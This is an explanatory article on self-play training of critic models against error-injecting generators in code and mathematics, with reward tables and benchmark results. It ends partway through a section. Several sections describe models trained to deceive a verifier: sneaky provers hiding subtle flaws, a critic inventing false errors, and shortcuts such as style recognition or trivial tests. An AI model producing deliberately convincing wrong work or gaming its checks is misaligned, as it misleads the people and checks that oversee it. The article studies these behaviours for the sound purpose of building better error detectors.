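# Self-play between error-injecting generators and critic models

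## Why critics are trained on planted errors, and how the game works

In research on language models, a critic is a model that judges whether a piece of work, usually another model's output, contains an error. Some critics also locate the error and explain why it is wrong. Self-play between an error-injecting generator and a critic trains the critic without paying people to mark errors. One model, the injector, plants an error in correct work. An automatic test, the confirmation check, establishes that the error is real, and the critic has to find it. Both models learn from the result, and the retrained pair plays the next round. Researchers have built such games for computer code, mathematical reasoning and answers based on documents.

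### What a critic is for, and why labels are scarce

Developers commonly train chat assistants on human ratings of their answers, which works only as long as the raters notice the faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), OpenAI contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent about fifty minutes reviewing each code example and still caught fewer bugs than CriticGPT, the critic that the OpenAI team had trained. CriticGPT also reported bugs that were not there, and such false alarms can mislead the people it is meant to help. A critic can also help while a model is still working, by rejecting a faulty step in its reasoning so that the model writes it again.

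To learn this job, a critic needs many examples with known faults. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give three reasons in *SPC* why such examples are scarce for mathematical reasoning. First, only people with the relevant expertise can find a strong model's mistakes. Second, their labels become outdated because the next model makes different mistakes. Third, individual reasoning steps have no answer key. A program can compare the final answer with a reference, but this reveals little about the steps before it, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer.

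For *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, which took over 500 hours. One process reward model (a model that scores each step, usually without explaining the score) reached only 37.3 on these solutions, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench, an older test of finding the first error in a solution. The drop hints at how labels age, but it is not a clean measure because part of it must come from the harder problems.

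People first planted errors by hand. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested early critics on summaries that people had written to mislead, and McAleese's team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Models can now produce errors far more cheaply, but errors from a fixed source soon become too easy for the critic. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the critic got worse in a second round of training against an injector that never changed.

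Planting solves the labelling problem by reversing the order of work. Whoever alters a correct line knows which line it is and what stood there before, so the label comes with the error. McAleese and colleagues had a further reason: many ordinary answers contain no serious fault, and a rater can judge a critique much more easily when the rater knows which bug it ought to mention. The drawback is that planted errors need not resemble natural ones. In the OpenAI data the inserted bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to spot, than bugs from ordinary model output. (The comparison is a little unfair, since the ordinary bugs were ones that a rater had already caught.)

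### The five parts of the loop

Every version of the game has the same five parts.

1. A supply of correct work. In mathematics this is a set of solutions with known answers, in code a set of programs that pass their tests, and in document-based tasks a set of questions with their source documents and answers.
2. An injector, which rewrites part of the correct work so that it becomes wrong, or writes a wrong answer from scratch.
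3. A confirmation check. For code it runs unit tests, small programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. For mathematics it may compare the final answer with a reference, or let a model complete the solution several times from the altered line and count how often the answer still comes out right.
4. A critic, which reads the problem and the work and gives a verdict.
5. Rewards for both players, computed from the confirmation check and the verdict.

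The critic's training must also include correct, unaltered work. Suppose the critic gets +1 for each right verdict and −1 for each wrong one. If it saw only planted errors, it could score +1 every time by always answering "there is an error", without reading the work. If half of the examples are correct, that strategy averages zero, while a critic that is right on three quarters of each kind averages +0.5. For this reason, Chen and colleagues mix correct and wrong steps in equal numbers, as do Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*.

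Some untrained critics already flag almost every step as wrong. Chen and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B to act as a critic on DeltaBench, a collection of human-labelled reasoning steps. It flagged 95.0% of the wrong steps but recognised only 3.3% of the correct ones. The plain average of these figures is 49.1, about what random guessing would score. Their harmonic mean is only 6.4, and researchers often report it because it stays low whenever either figure is low. The weaker models that Pandit and colleagues tested had the opposite problem and accepted nearly every step.

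### The payoffs, and a small example

Two published sets of rewards show the basic scheme and one variation on it.

| Outcome | Injector, Chen and colleagues | Injector, Juneja and colleagues | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alteration is not an error | −1 | −1 | Chen: does not see it. Juneja: +1 for accepting it, −1 for a false alarm |
| Real error, critic reports it | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Real error, critic misses it | +1 | +1 | −1 |
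| Unaltered work, critic accepts it | none | none | +1 |
| Unaltered work, critic reports an error | none | none | −1 |

The penalty in the top row stops the injector from earning the reward for a missed error by handing over correct work, which the critic would rightly accept. The two schemes differ in how they score a real error that the critic catches. Juneja and colleagues score it higher than a failed alteration, so an injector that never fools the critic still has a reason to produce real errors. The other scheme gives both outcomes the same penalty.

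In a made-up problem, a shop receives 12 boxes of 15 pencils, 20 pencils are broken, and the task is to find how many are sound. The correct solution is "12 × 15 = 180" and then "180 − 20 = 160". The injector changes the first line to "12 × 15 = 170". To confirm that this is a real error, a solver completes the solution eight times from each version of the line. It gets 160 every time from the original and 150 from the altered line, so the error is confirmed. The critic then reads the problem and the altered line. If it answers that 12 × 10 is 120 and 12 × 5 is 60, which makes 180, it earns +1 and the injector gets −1. If it accepts the line, it gets −1 and the injector earns +1.

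If the injector had written "15 × 12 = 180", the solver would still have reached 160, and the injector would have been penalised for making a harmless change. A more capable injector would leave the multiplication alone and continue with "20% of the pencils are broken, so 180 − 36 = 144". The arithmetic is correct, but the step treats 20 pencils as 20 per cent, so a critic that only checks the arithmetic will miss the error.

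### How the models learn from the rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several outputs, a program scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Nobody has to write an ideal output. The algorithm does need a baseline to compare each score against, because a reward of +1 means little on a line that the critic judges correctly every time. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm still in wide use, gets this baseline by training an additional network to predict the expected reward. The reinforcement-learning literature also calls that network a "critic", although it doesn't look for errors.

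*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which several of the error games use. For each task the model writes a group of outputs, and the group supplies its own standard:

advantage of an output = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The full method also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for moving far from a reference version of itself.

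Suppose the critic judges the altered pencil line eight times, the group size that Zou, Wei and colleagues (2025) chose for *Hide and Seek with LLMs*. Six verdicts are right and earn +1; two are wrong and earn −1. The mean is 0.5. The rewards lie 0.5 above it or 1.5 below it, and their standard deviation is 0.87. Each right verdict therefore gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Other results give these values:

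| Right verdicts out of 8 | Advantage of each right verdict | Advantage of each wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | – |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

When all eight verdicts are right, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is always zero. The same happens when all eight are wrong. The standard deviation is zero too, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator (Zou and colleagues use one hundred-millionth) to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the model learns nothing about the task from these eight attempts.

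During the training run behind *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement-learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the model always solved a growing share of the problems, so fewer of them contributed to training. The developers began to discard groups of answers that were all right or all wrong and to sample replacements. With this change, the last of several, the score on a mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50. Likewise, a planted error is useful to a critic trained with GRPO only while the critic sometimes catches it and sometimes misses it. This is why there is interest in an injector that keeps pace with the critic, and in rewards that depend on difficulty. The injector also learns nothing from a group of attempts if none of them fools the critic and all earn the same reward.

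Another limitation of GRPO is that when the reward comes only at the end, every token in an output receives the same advantage, as Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) show in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. If a critique reaches the right verdict through a muddled explanation, training therefore reinforces the explanation along with the verdict.

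### Self-play, zero-sum games and equilibrium

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Its best-known successes are in board games such as Go, where a program plays against itself and so faces a stronger opponent as it improves. Work on critics uses the term more loosely. The two players usually start from the same model, but they do different jobs, and one can improve much faster than the other.

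A game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. In the scheme of Chen's team, each confirmed error is zero-sum because one side gets +1 and the other −1. The whole game is not, because the injector loses a point that nobody gains when its alteration is harmless, and only the critic gains or loses points on unaltered work. In the game of Juneja and colleagues, the rewards don't cancel out even when the critic catches a real error, since they are 0 and +1. They therefore describe it as a general-sum game, the term for games without the zero-sum restriction.

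A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing its own while the other's stays the same. For example, suppose an injector can plant either an arithmetic slip or a misreading of the problem, and a critic has time to look for only one of them. If the critic always checks the arithmetic, the injector does best to plant misreadings. The critic should then look for misreadings, and the injector should go back to arithmetic, so no fixed pair of choices is stable. In equilibrium, each player chooses at random with equal odds. If the critic instead checked arithmetic 60% of the time, an injector that planted only misreadings would win 60% of the games.

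Juneja and colleagues prove that their game has at least one equilibrium, but they note that this does not guarantee that any set of network weights can play it, or that step-by-step training would reach it. At equilibrium, the critic would have no better strategy against this injector, but that would not make it good in general, because the injector's errors may cover only part of what goes wrong in real work.

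### Separate or shared models, critics or fixers

Some designs use separate models for the injector and the critic. Chen and colleagues fine-tune two copies of one base model, one for each role. The two roles in *Hallucination Self-Play* share a starting point but no weights, and *SWE-growth* (2026), a system for repairing software, also updates its players separately. Separation lets developers freeze one player while the other trains, or pair a new injector with an older critic. In other designs, such as *Hide and Seek with LLMs* and *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), a single model plays both roles and is prompted for each one. Using one model saves memory, and practice at hiding errors might help it find them.

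The evidence for such a transfer is suggestive at best. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), an agent that learned both to plant and to repair bugs did better than agents trained on only one task. But the repair-only agent trained on bugs left over from earlier runs, while the full system kept producing new ones. The fresher supply of bugs could explain the difference as well as practice in planting them could.

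Like SWE-growth, these last two code systems have no critic in the strict sense. The injector instead plays against a fixer, which must repair the planted error rather than describe it. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, the fixer receives the task, the broken program and the output of the failed tests, then writes a new version, which is run against the tests. A fixer is much less likely than a critic to earn a reward by chance, because guessing "error" or "no error" at random is right half the time, while a random edit almost never makes a broken program pass. But because the fixer is only given broken programs, it gets no practice at the critic's whole job, which is deciding whether a program contains a bug at all.

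Zou and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their critic writes a diagnosis, and a separate model with frozen weights uses it to try to correct the work. The critic gets a higher reward if the correction succeeds, so the reward depends partly on whether the diagnosis helped, which a right-or-wrong verdict cannot measure.

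## Bug detectors and test writers trained against makers of faulty code

In *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021) described BugLab, a Microsoft Research system that trained an injector against a critic on Python code. The injector, which they call a bug selector, only chooses from a fixed list of small edits. In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) let a language model write whole programs freely and trained a second model to write tests that expose the wrong ones.

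### An injector that chooses from a list

BugLab's list covers four kinds of mistake: using the wrong variable, swapping two function arguments, using the wrong operator (such as > for >=), and using the wrong constant (a whole number from −2 to 2, True, or False). Programmers make these mistakes when they mistype or copy and paste, and often overlook them. One short example function in the paper allows 63 different edits.

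Every edit on the list can be undone by another edit on the list, so the label gives both the bug's location and its repair. The critic (the paper's "detector") takes a function as input and assigns a probability to each location where an edit is possible and to the option that there is no bug. It also assigns a probability to each possible repair at each location. The injector has the same network design but uses it to choose which edit to make.

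Ideally, the critic would train on the hardest possible edit of each function. Training would then look for the critic weights θ that minimise

average over functions s of [ maximum over edits r of L_θ(r(s), r⁻¹) ]

Here r(s) is the function after the edit and r⁻¹ is the repair. L is the critic's loss, which is large when the critic gives the right repair a low probability. Finding the maximum would mean running the critic on every possible edit of every function, which takes far too long. Allamanis and colleagues therefore replace the search with the injector, whose weights are φ, and train both models on one objective:

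max over φ, min over θ, of the average of L_θ(r(s), r⁻¹), with r drawn from the injector

The critic's training pushes the loss down and the injector's training pushes it up, so the game is zero-sum.

The two models take turns training. The injector draws five edits for each function, and the critic trains on the edited versions and the original. The updated critic then scores the same five edits, and the injector trains to choose the one with the highest loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the critic gives to the right repair. Suppose a function contains the lines `if attempts >= limit:` and `block(user, reason)`. If the injector swaps the arguments of `block` and the critic gives the right repair a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If the injector changes `>=` to `>` and the critic gives the right repair a probability of only 0.05, the loss is 3.0.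 The injector therefore learns to change the operator in functions like this one. Because the hardest of the five edits serves as its training target, the injector doesn't need reinforcement learning.

The system never checks whether an edit creates a bug. Its designers assumed that every edit does, but some don't. For example, Python's `find` function returns −1 when it finds nothing and never returns anything lower, so changing a check for "equal to −1" to "at most −1" has no effect. The critic cannot distinguish such an edit from ordinary correct code, so its loss is high and the objective favours an injector that makes harmless edits. Chen's and Juneja's later games remove this incentive by penalising harmless edits.

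### Real bugs and false alarms

To test the critic on real mistakes, Allamanis and colleagues searched the histories of 285,000 Python packages for changes in which the only edit to a file matched an edit on their list. One of the researchers reviewed about 9,000 candidates and removed those that did not look like bug fixes, leaving 2,374 bugs. Since all of these bugs fit the list, the results below don't measure how well the critic handles other kinds of bug. The results are percentages for a graph neural network, which reads a program as a set of linked parts instead of as plain text.

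| Source of the training bugs | Randomly inserted bugs: right verdict and repair | Real bugs: located and repaired | Real functions after the fix: accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of random edits | 62.4 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| Fresh random edits | 69.4 | 21.2 | 47.5 |
| Trained injector | 69.6 | 24.2 | 32.9 |
| Trained injector, more varied code | 70.3 | 26.4 | 32.6 |

In the last row, the training code was also changed in ways meant to preserve its behaviour, such as renaming variables and deleting comments. The difference between the two middle rows is therefore the fairest measure of the injector's effect. On real bugs, that difference is 3.0 points, or about 70 more bugs found and repaired. A second type of network gained 3.4 points. The injector made almost no difference on randomly inserted bugs, perhaps because many of them are easy and the critic could already handle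 them.

The results in the right-hand column are less encouraging. A critic trained against the injector reported a bug in two out of three correct functions and did worse here than a critic trained on fresh random edits. Training on the harmless edits may be partly responsible, since it teaches the critic to report correct code. The trained injector did help if a user sets a stricter threshold and looks only at the most confident warnings. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between false alarms and missed bugs over all thresholds, rose from 0.108 to 0.160.

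That is still a low figure, and most of the warnings were wrong when the team ran the best critic on popular Python packages. Of 1,000 warnings, 19 pointed to real bugs and about 98% were false alarms. The team reported 11 of the bugs, and the projects had accepted six of the fixes by the time of publication. One bug was in Apache TinkerPop, where a programmer had apparently copied a line that tests `write_partition` and forgotten to change the name to `read_partitions`. Most of the false alarms concerned constants. Many of these are settings, such as the number of times a program retries a connection, and another value would work just as well.

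Even a much better critic would have trouble with released code, because few simple bugs survive in it. If one function in a thousand contains a bug and the critic wrongly flags 1% of the correct ones, it raises about ten false alarms for every real bug.

The injector learned to make harder bugs. A separately trained critic located and repaired 64.2% of the edits the injector chose after half a day of training, and 60.5% of those it chose after six and a half days. But the injector's mix of bugs did not become more like the mix in real code. Swapped arguments made up 8.4% of random edits and 23.8% of the trained injector's, compared with 11.9% of real bugs. So the mix can drift away from that of real bugs even when the injector can only choose from a short list of edits.

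### Imitating real broken code

*Break-It-Fix-It* (Yasunaga and Liang, 2021) trains its injector, the "breaker", to imitate real errors. It targets code that does not parse or compile, so the parser or compiler serves as the confirmation check. Confusingly, the paper calls this program the critic. In each round, a fixer first tries to repair real broken code, and the check keeps the repairs that succeed. The breaker then trains on these pairs in reverse, learning to turn the repaired code back into the broken original. Next, it breaks a large stock of good code, and the check discards any that still parses or compiles. The fixer then trains on both sets of pairs.

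After two rounds, the fixer repaired 90.5% of a held-out set of broken Python snippets from GitHub, up from 62.0% when it had trained only on random edits. Without the parser's checks on the training pairs, it repaired 84.0%. Leaving out the breaker's examples lowered the repair rate by only 1.9 points, but by 8.2 points when just a tenth of the real broken code was available, so the breaker is most useful where real errors are scarce. Training does not reward the breaker for defeating the fixer, which removes one cause of drift but also any pressure towards harder errors. The parser checks only syntax, so a repair counts as a success if the code parses and differs from the original by fewer than five tokens, regardless of what the program does.

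### Test writers against programs that pass the current test

Catching logic errors requires running the program. In ATGen, the critic is a test writer that reads a programming problem and a faulty program, then produces an input and the output it expects. The test succeeds if a reference solution gives the expected output and the faulty program crashes or gives a different one. Without the first condition, the test writer could succeed with a wrong expected output, such as 5 for 2 + 2, which every correct program would fail to produce. The condition also limits false alarms, because a correct program always passes a test whose expected output is right.

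Li and colleagues train the test writer with GRPO. It gets one reward for a correct expected output and, only if that output is correct, another for exposing the fault. A third reward, with the same weight, is for following the required format.

The faulty programs come from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that receives only the problem and tries to solve it. An attempt enters the training data if it passes the test writer's latest test but fails at least one human-written test for the problem. Suppose the task is to count the different numbers in a list, and the test writer offers the list 4, 4, 7 with the expected answer 2. A program that starts at one and adds one whenever a number differs from the previous one passes this test. But it would answer 3 for the list 4, 7, 4, where the correct answer is also 2, so the human-written tests are likely to catch it. The test writer then has to find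 a list like 4, 7, 4 that exposes the error.

The code generator is not trained, although the paper's abstract describes it as crafting ever harder bugs. The programs become harder only through selection, because a better test lets fewer wrong programs through. Raising the limit from ten attempts per search to thirty increased the share of wrong programs that got through only from 17.1% to 23.7%.

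The search has two modes. In the unconditional mode, the system looks for a new program for every training example. The conditional mode, which the paper calls adaptive, saves a good deal of sampling by looking for a new program only when the test writer can already expose the current one, and otherwise keeping it.

The starting collection held 16,822 faulty programs for problems from APPS and Codeforces, and another 911 served as the test set. The next table gives percentages of the tests written for these 911 programs. UTGen is an earlier test writer trained on fixed examples. The trained models all start from Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family.

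| Test writer | Expected output correct | Fault exposed | Fault exposed, hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, untrained for the task | 41.2 | 23.4 | 20.1 |
| UTGen, 7B | 31.8 | 16.2 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained for the task | 26.6 | 14.4 | 7.6 |
| 7B, without the adversarial loop | 71.6 | 34.0 | 18.4 |
| 7B, unconditional | 75.0 | 34.6 | 19.7 |
| 7B, conditional | 74.4 | 37.0 | 21.1 |
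| 3B, without the adversarial loop | 67.0 | 30.0 | 19.1 |
| 3B, unconditional | 68.9 | 32.4 | 21.4 |
| 3B, conditional | 70.4 | 31.0 | 19.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning on the fixed collection, which took the 7B model from 14.4% to 34.0%. The adversarial loop added at most 3.0 points, or 27 of the 911 programs, and only 0.6 in the unconditional mode. An appendix to the paper lists the conditional 7B model at 36.2% instead of 37.0%, so differences of less than a point mean little. The loop probably helps a bit, since both modes beat the version without it at both sizes. But there is little reason to prefer one mode over the other, since the conditional mode did better with the 7B model and worse with the 3B model.

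If the loop taught the test writer to find subtler faults, its benefit should be largest on the hardest third of the programs. The 7B model in the conditional mode gained 2.6 points there, compared with 3.3 on the easiest third. GPT-4-turbo also comes close to the trained models on the hardest third, although this comparison favors GPT-4-turbo because those are the programs on which untrained Qwen2.5-7B did worst.

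The inputs most likely to expose a fault are often unusual, which makes the right output hard to work out. In a run without the loop, Li and colleagues rewarded inputs that exposed the fault even if the expected output was wrong. The inputs then exposed 62.6% of the faults, but only 44.7% of the expected outputs were right, and the rate of valid exposures stayed at about 30%. The finished test writer still helped in choosing among several candidate solutions. With ten of its tests, the chosen program was correct 35.0% of the time, compared with 30.7% for UTGen's tests and 38.3% for those of human experts.

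### Listed edits, planted faults and honest mistakes

Developers can use a list of edits to turn any function into training data, even if it has no tests, and they know exactly where the bug is. But the critic is never trained on misread problems or badly chosen algorithms, because neither is on the list. A model that writes faulty code freely can make those mistakes too, but each problem then needs a reference solution or a good set of tests, and the location of the bug is unknown. That matters little for a test writer, which only has to show that the program fails. Later systems let the injector write freely in whole code repositories, where it can use the projects' own tests.

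With free generation, it may be better not to ask for faults at all. In one experiment, Li and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to write programs that pass the current test and contain a hidden error. The test writer trained on these programs exposed 32.7% of the faults in the conditional mode, compared with 36.2% for one trained on failed attempts to solve the problem. The version with no adversarial loop exposed 34.0%, so the planted errors seem to have made the test writer worse. However, the test set also consisted of GPT-4o-mini's failed attempts, which gave an advantage to a test writer trained on more of them. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* likewise found that an unconstrained injector drifts towards unrealistic bugs. It mentions fixed lists like BugLab's as a known remedy that reduces variety, though the surplus of swapped arguments shows that the remedy is only partial.

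Another way to keep the faults natural is to reward the code model for correct code, as *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does. It trains both models, rewarding the code model for passing more tests and the test writer for valid tests that the code model fails. The errors are therefore unintended, and the test writer needs better tests to find them as they become rarer. The two roles need separate models, because a single model that could read its own program while writing the tests might write trivial tests to earn the reward for passing them. The system also stores the tests that the code model has failed and reuses them in later training to catch old bugs that return.

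A 3B code model trained this way averaged 66.2% on three programming benchmarks, compared with 65.1% when it trained on human-annotated tests and 64.7% when one model played both roles and wrote its tests without seeing the program. At 7B, the lead over each alternative shrank to about 0.3 points. Letting the test writer read the program seems to matter, because when Wang and colleagues hid it, the average of their 1.5B code model fell from 57.0% to 55.0%.

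Tests cannot confirm every kind of fault. *Code Wars* (Astekin, Sen and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make software harder to maintain even though it may run correctly. In its proof of concept, an attacker writes flawed code, a defender looks for the flaws, and a judge, also a language model, decides between them. In a preliminary evaluation, accuracy in detecting technical debt rose from 19.73% to 49.66%. Because the judge is a language model, an attacker might also win by writing code that misleads it, which would not work against a parser or a reference solution.

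## Sneaky provers against a verifier

A game can reward an attacker for misleading a language model as long as a separate test determines which errors are real. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI built such a game for school mathematics, where every problem has a reference answer. They trained one model to write wrong solutions that a smaller model would accept, and trained the smaller model to reject them. They mainly wanted correct solutions that people can check easily, but researchers later reused the adversarial half of the design in games for training critics.

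*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for small neural networks. A weak verifier answers a yes-or-no question and is rewarded for being right. A stronger prover sends it a message and is rewarded whenever the verifier says yes, so the prover helps when the true answer is yes and deceives when it is no. In one experiment, the verifier had to identify the colour of a plus sign but could look at only part of the image, and the prover's message told it where to look. The researchers then froze the verifier and trained the prover further to fool it. This attack failed, but it always succeeded against a verifier trained with a prover that only helped. Anil and colleagues also proved that the outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, its best choice is to send messages that reveal nothing.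 If the verifier does, before it sees the question, then at equilibrium it accepts true proofs and rejects all false ones.

### One prover in two roles

In the OpenAI game, the verifier is a critic that reads a whole solution and scores how likely it is to be correct. A single larger model plays both the helpful prover, which should write correct solutions that the critic accepts, and the "sneaky" prover, the game's injector, which should write wrong solutions that the critic accepts. The injector is told that it is in a "dishonest mode", that it should include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and that it will get negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

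The confirmation check is a program that compares the final answer with the reference answer. Because the injector writes its solution from scratch, the check shows that there is an error but not where. It also misses wrong steps that still lead to the right answer, so Chen's later game, which plants errors in single steps, needs a finer check.

The problems came from GSM, a collection of grade-school word problems, and from 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT produced. Kirchner and colleagues gave half to the prover and half to the critic, so the two never trained on the same problem.

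Each round begins with the critic. It trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, and if one is correct and the other wrong, it should give the correct one the higher score V. The training objective turns the difference in scores into a probability:

P(correct solution ranked higher) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(V_correct − V_wrong))

If the correct solution scores 1.5 and the wrong one −0.5, the probability that the correct one ranks higher is 0.88, and training pushes it towards 1. In the first round, the wrong solutions are the starting prover's natural mistakes. In later rounds, solutions from all earlier provers replace some of them, always with equal numbers of correct and wrong ones. Both models restart from their original weights every round, so the verifier can only improve through changes in its training data. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*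 (2024) explains that a trick that fooled the verifier in one round stops working in the next, so the prover has to find another.

### Rewarding errors that convince

Once the critic is trained, the prover trains against it with PPO. For each problem and role, the critic scores a batch of solutions, and the training program subtracts the batch's mean score from each score. A solution that scores at or below the mean gets a reward of −1. If a solution scores above the mean, its reward is the difference when it fits the role and the negative of the difference when it doesn't.

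In the pencil problem, where the right answer is 160, four attempts by the injector might look like this (the scores are invented):

| Injector's solution | Critic's score | Distance from mean | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144, from reading 20 pencils as 20 per cent | 2.0 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| 160, the correct answer | 1.0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 150, from 12 × 15 = 170 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 200, from adding the broken pencils | −0.5 | −1.25 | −1 |

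The correct solution loses less than the two wrong ones that fail to convince, even though the injector is supposed to write wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule to put being convincing ahead of fitting the role. They also tried the opposite priority, giving a fixed penalty to every solution that did not fit the role and rewarding the rest with the critic's score. That version trained worse, and the number of steps the injector needed to fool the critic did not rise steadily from round to round.

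They attribute this to the two roles quickly developing different writing styles. A very small model could then tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones by surface features, so the critic could score well by recognising the injector's style without checking any mathematics. Under the rule in the table, the styles also separated in the first round, but by the last round the small model could do little better than guess. Any critic that sees planted errors from one source and correct work from another could use the same shortcut.

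### Why the critic is small

Kirchner and colleagues used a small critic as a stand-in for people, who may one day have to check the work of models more capable than themselves. Using a model also let them vary the gap in ability between critic and prover. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the critic in the main experiment had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

Critics with up to about a sixtieth of the prover's compute gave similar results. When the critic had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote rambling nonsense. A critic as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read, possibly because an injector very similar to the critic can predict the critic's mistakes. This would matter for later games, in which both players usually start from the same model.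 But the team did not tune the settings separately for each size, which might also explain the failures.

### Stronger critics and subtler errors

To test the critics, the team trained new injectors that shared no weights with the helpful prover. They ran these injectors against frozen critics from five rounds of training, under three reward rules, and counted the training steps each attack needed to succeed. The number generally rose with each round. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a critic with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A critic with a thousandth of the prover's compute was weaker, and two of the three attacks continued to succeed until the last round. These attacks resemble the critic's own training, so the results provide little evidence about its resistance to other methods.

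A dedicated injector may be worth having. The team also trained a prover with no assigned role, rewarding it only for a high score from the critic. Such a prover eventually starts producing convincing wrong solutions, and critics trained on these solutions became harder to fool in the same way. However, these critics improved only some of the time against injectors trained to be wrong.

The injector's errors also changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the injector worked correctly up to the last line and then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and calculated correctly from there, getting 75.

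GPT-4 rated the validity of small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low, so the errors had become fewer and more isolated, but GPT-4 could still detect them. They were hard for a small critic or a hurried reader to spot, but perhaps not for a strong critic.

There is only weak evidence that the sneaky solutions became harder for hurried readers to judge. In a pilot study, ten contractors had one minute to judge each solution, and their accuracy fell from round to round. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused the fall, although practice would have raised their accuracy. The main study was much better, with 75 contractors, a 45-second limit and 15,983 judgements in random order, but it was designed to test the helpful prover. The contractors judged that prover's solutions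 from later rounds faster and more accurately.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the injector "might be useful as a tampering model for training critique models", but they did not try this. Their critic gives only a score. To train a critic that explains errors, a developer would also need to know where each error lies.

### The cost in accuracy

Training the prover only to reach correct answers gave the highest accuracy, but its solutions became long and eventually unintelligible. OpenAI reported that contractors with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones. Training against the critic kept the solutions readable but achieved only half the gain in accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the difference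 at 60% against 80%.

Part of the loss in accuracy may come from having one model play both roles, since the helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round, as the injector got better at producing wrong answers. Another likely cause is that the prover has to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee separated these jobs. They trained a solver only for correct answers and had a second model, the translator, rewrite its solution to be easier to check while keeping the answer. The injector was a "sneaky translator" that was given the reference answer, so it didn't have to solve the problem to avoid the right answer.

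With Llama-2-7B as the solver, 57.0% of the answers were correct before translation and 56.9% after. A prover trained in the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. That gap may exaggerate the benefit of separation, because the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee also did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

A developer who only wants a critic can avoid the tax by leaving out the helpful prover and taking correct solutions from elsewhere, as Chen and Juneja do in their games.

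### A critic that lies about correct work

In the games so far, the deceiver hides an error in a solution. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Critic-Discernment Game, in which the deceiver instead reports an error that does not exist, and the prover has to decide whether to believe the report.

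The prover first solves a mathematics problem, and a program compares its answer with the reference. If the answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake without correcting it. If the answer is right, a misleading critic invents a mistake. The prover isn't told which critic it faces and must keep or revise its solution. The helpful critic wins if the prover then reaches the right answer, and the misleading critic wins if the prover changes its right answer to a wrong one. The prover earns a reward of 1 for ending with the right answer and a bonus if its first answer was right.

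Both critics receive the same prompt, which states that the solution is wrong, to keep the prover from recognising the lying critic by its style. This only partly guards against the shortcut that Kirchner's team found, because the critics train separately and their styles could still diverge.

To select training data, Wang and colleagues have the prover respond four times to each critique. They keep a misleading critique if it fools the prover at least three times, and a helpful one if it leads to the right answer at least twice. The prover trains on equal numbers of correct first answers, successful corrections and answers that stayed correct despite a misleading critique. They ran two rounds of training.

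The first round achieved little with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probably because the untrained misleading critic was bad at misleading the prover. In one game, it wrote in the middle of its attack that the solution contained no mistake. After the second round, the prover resisted the first-round misleading critic 56.3% of the time, up from 24.0%. The next table compares the trained prover with several alternatives. MATH500 contains 500 competition-style problems, and GSM8K contains easier school problems. Error detection is measured by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The last two columns show how many percentage points the model gained or lost when it rechecked its own answers.

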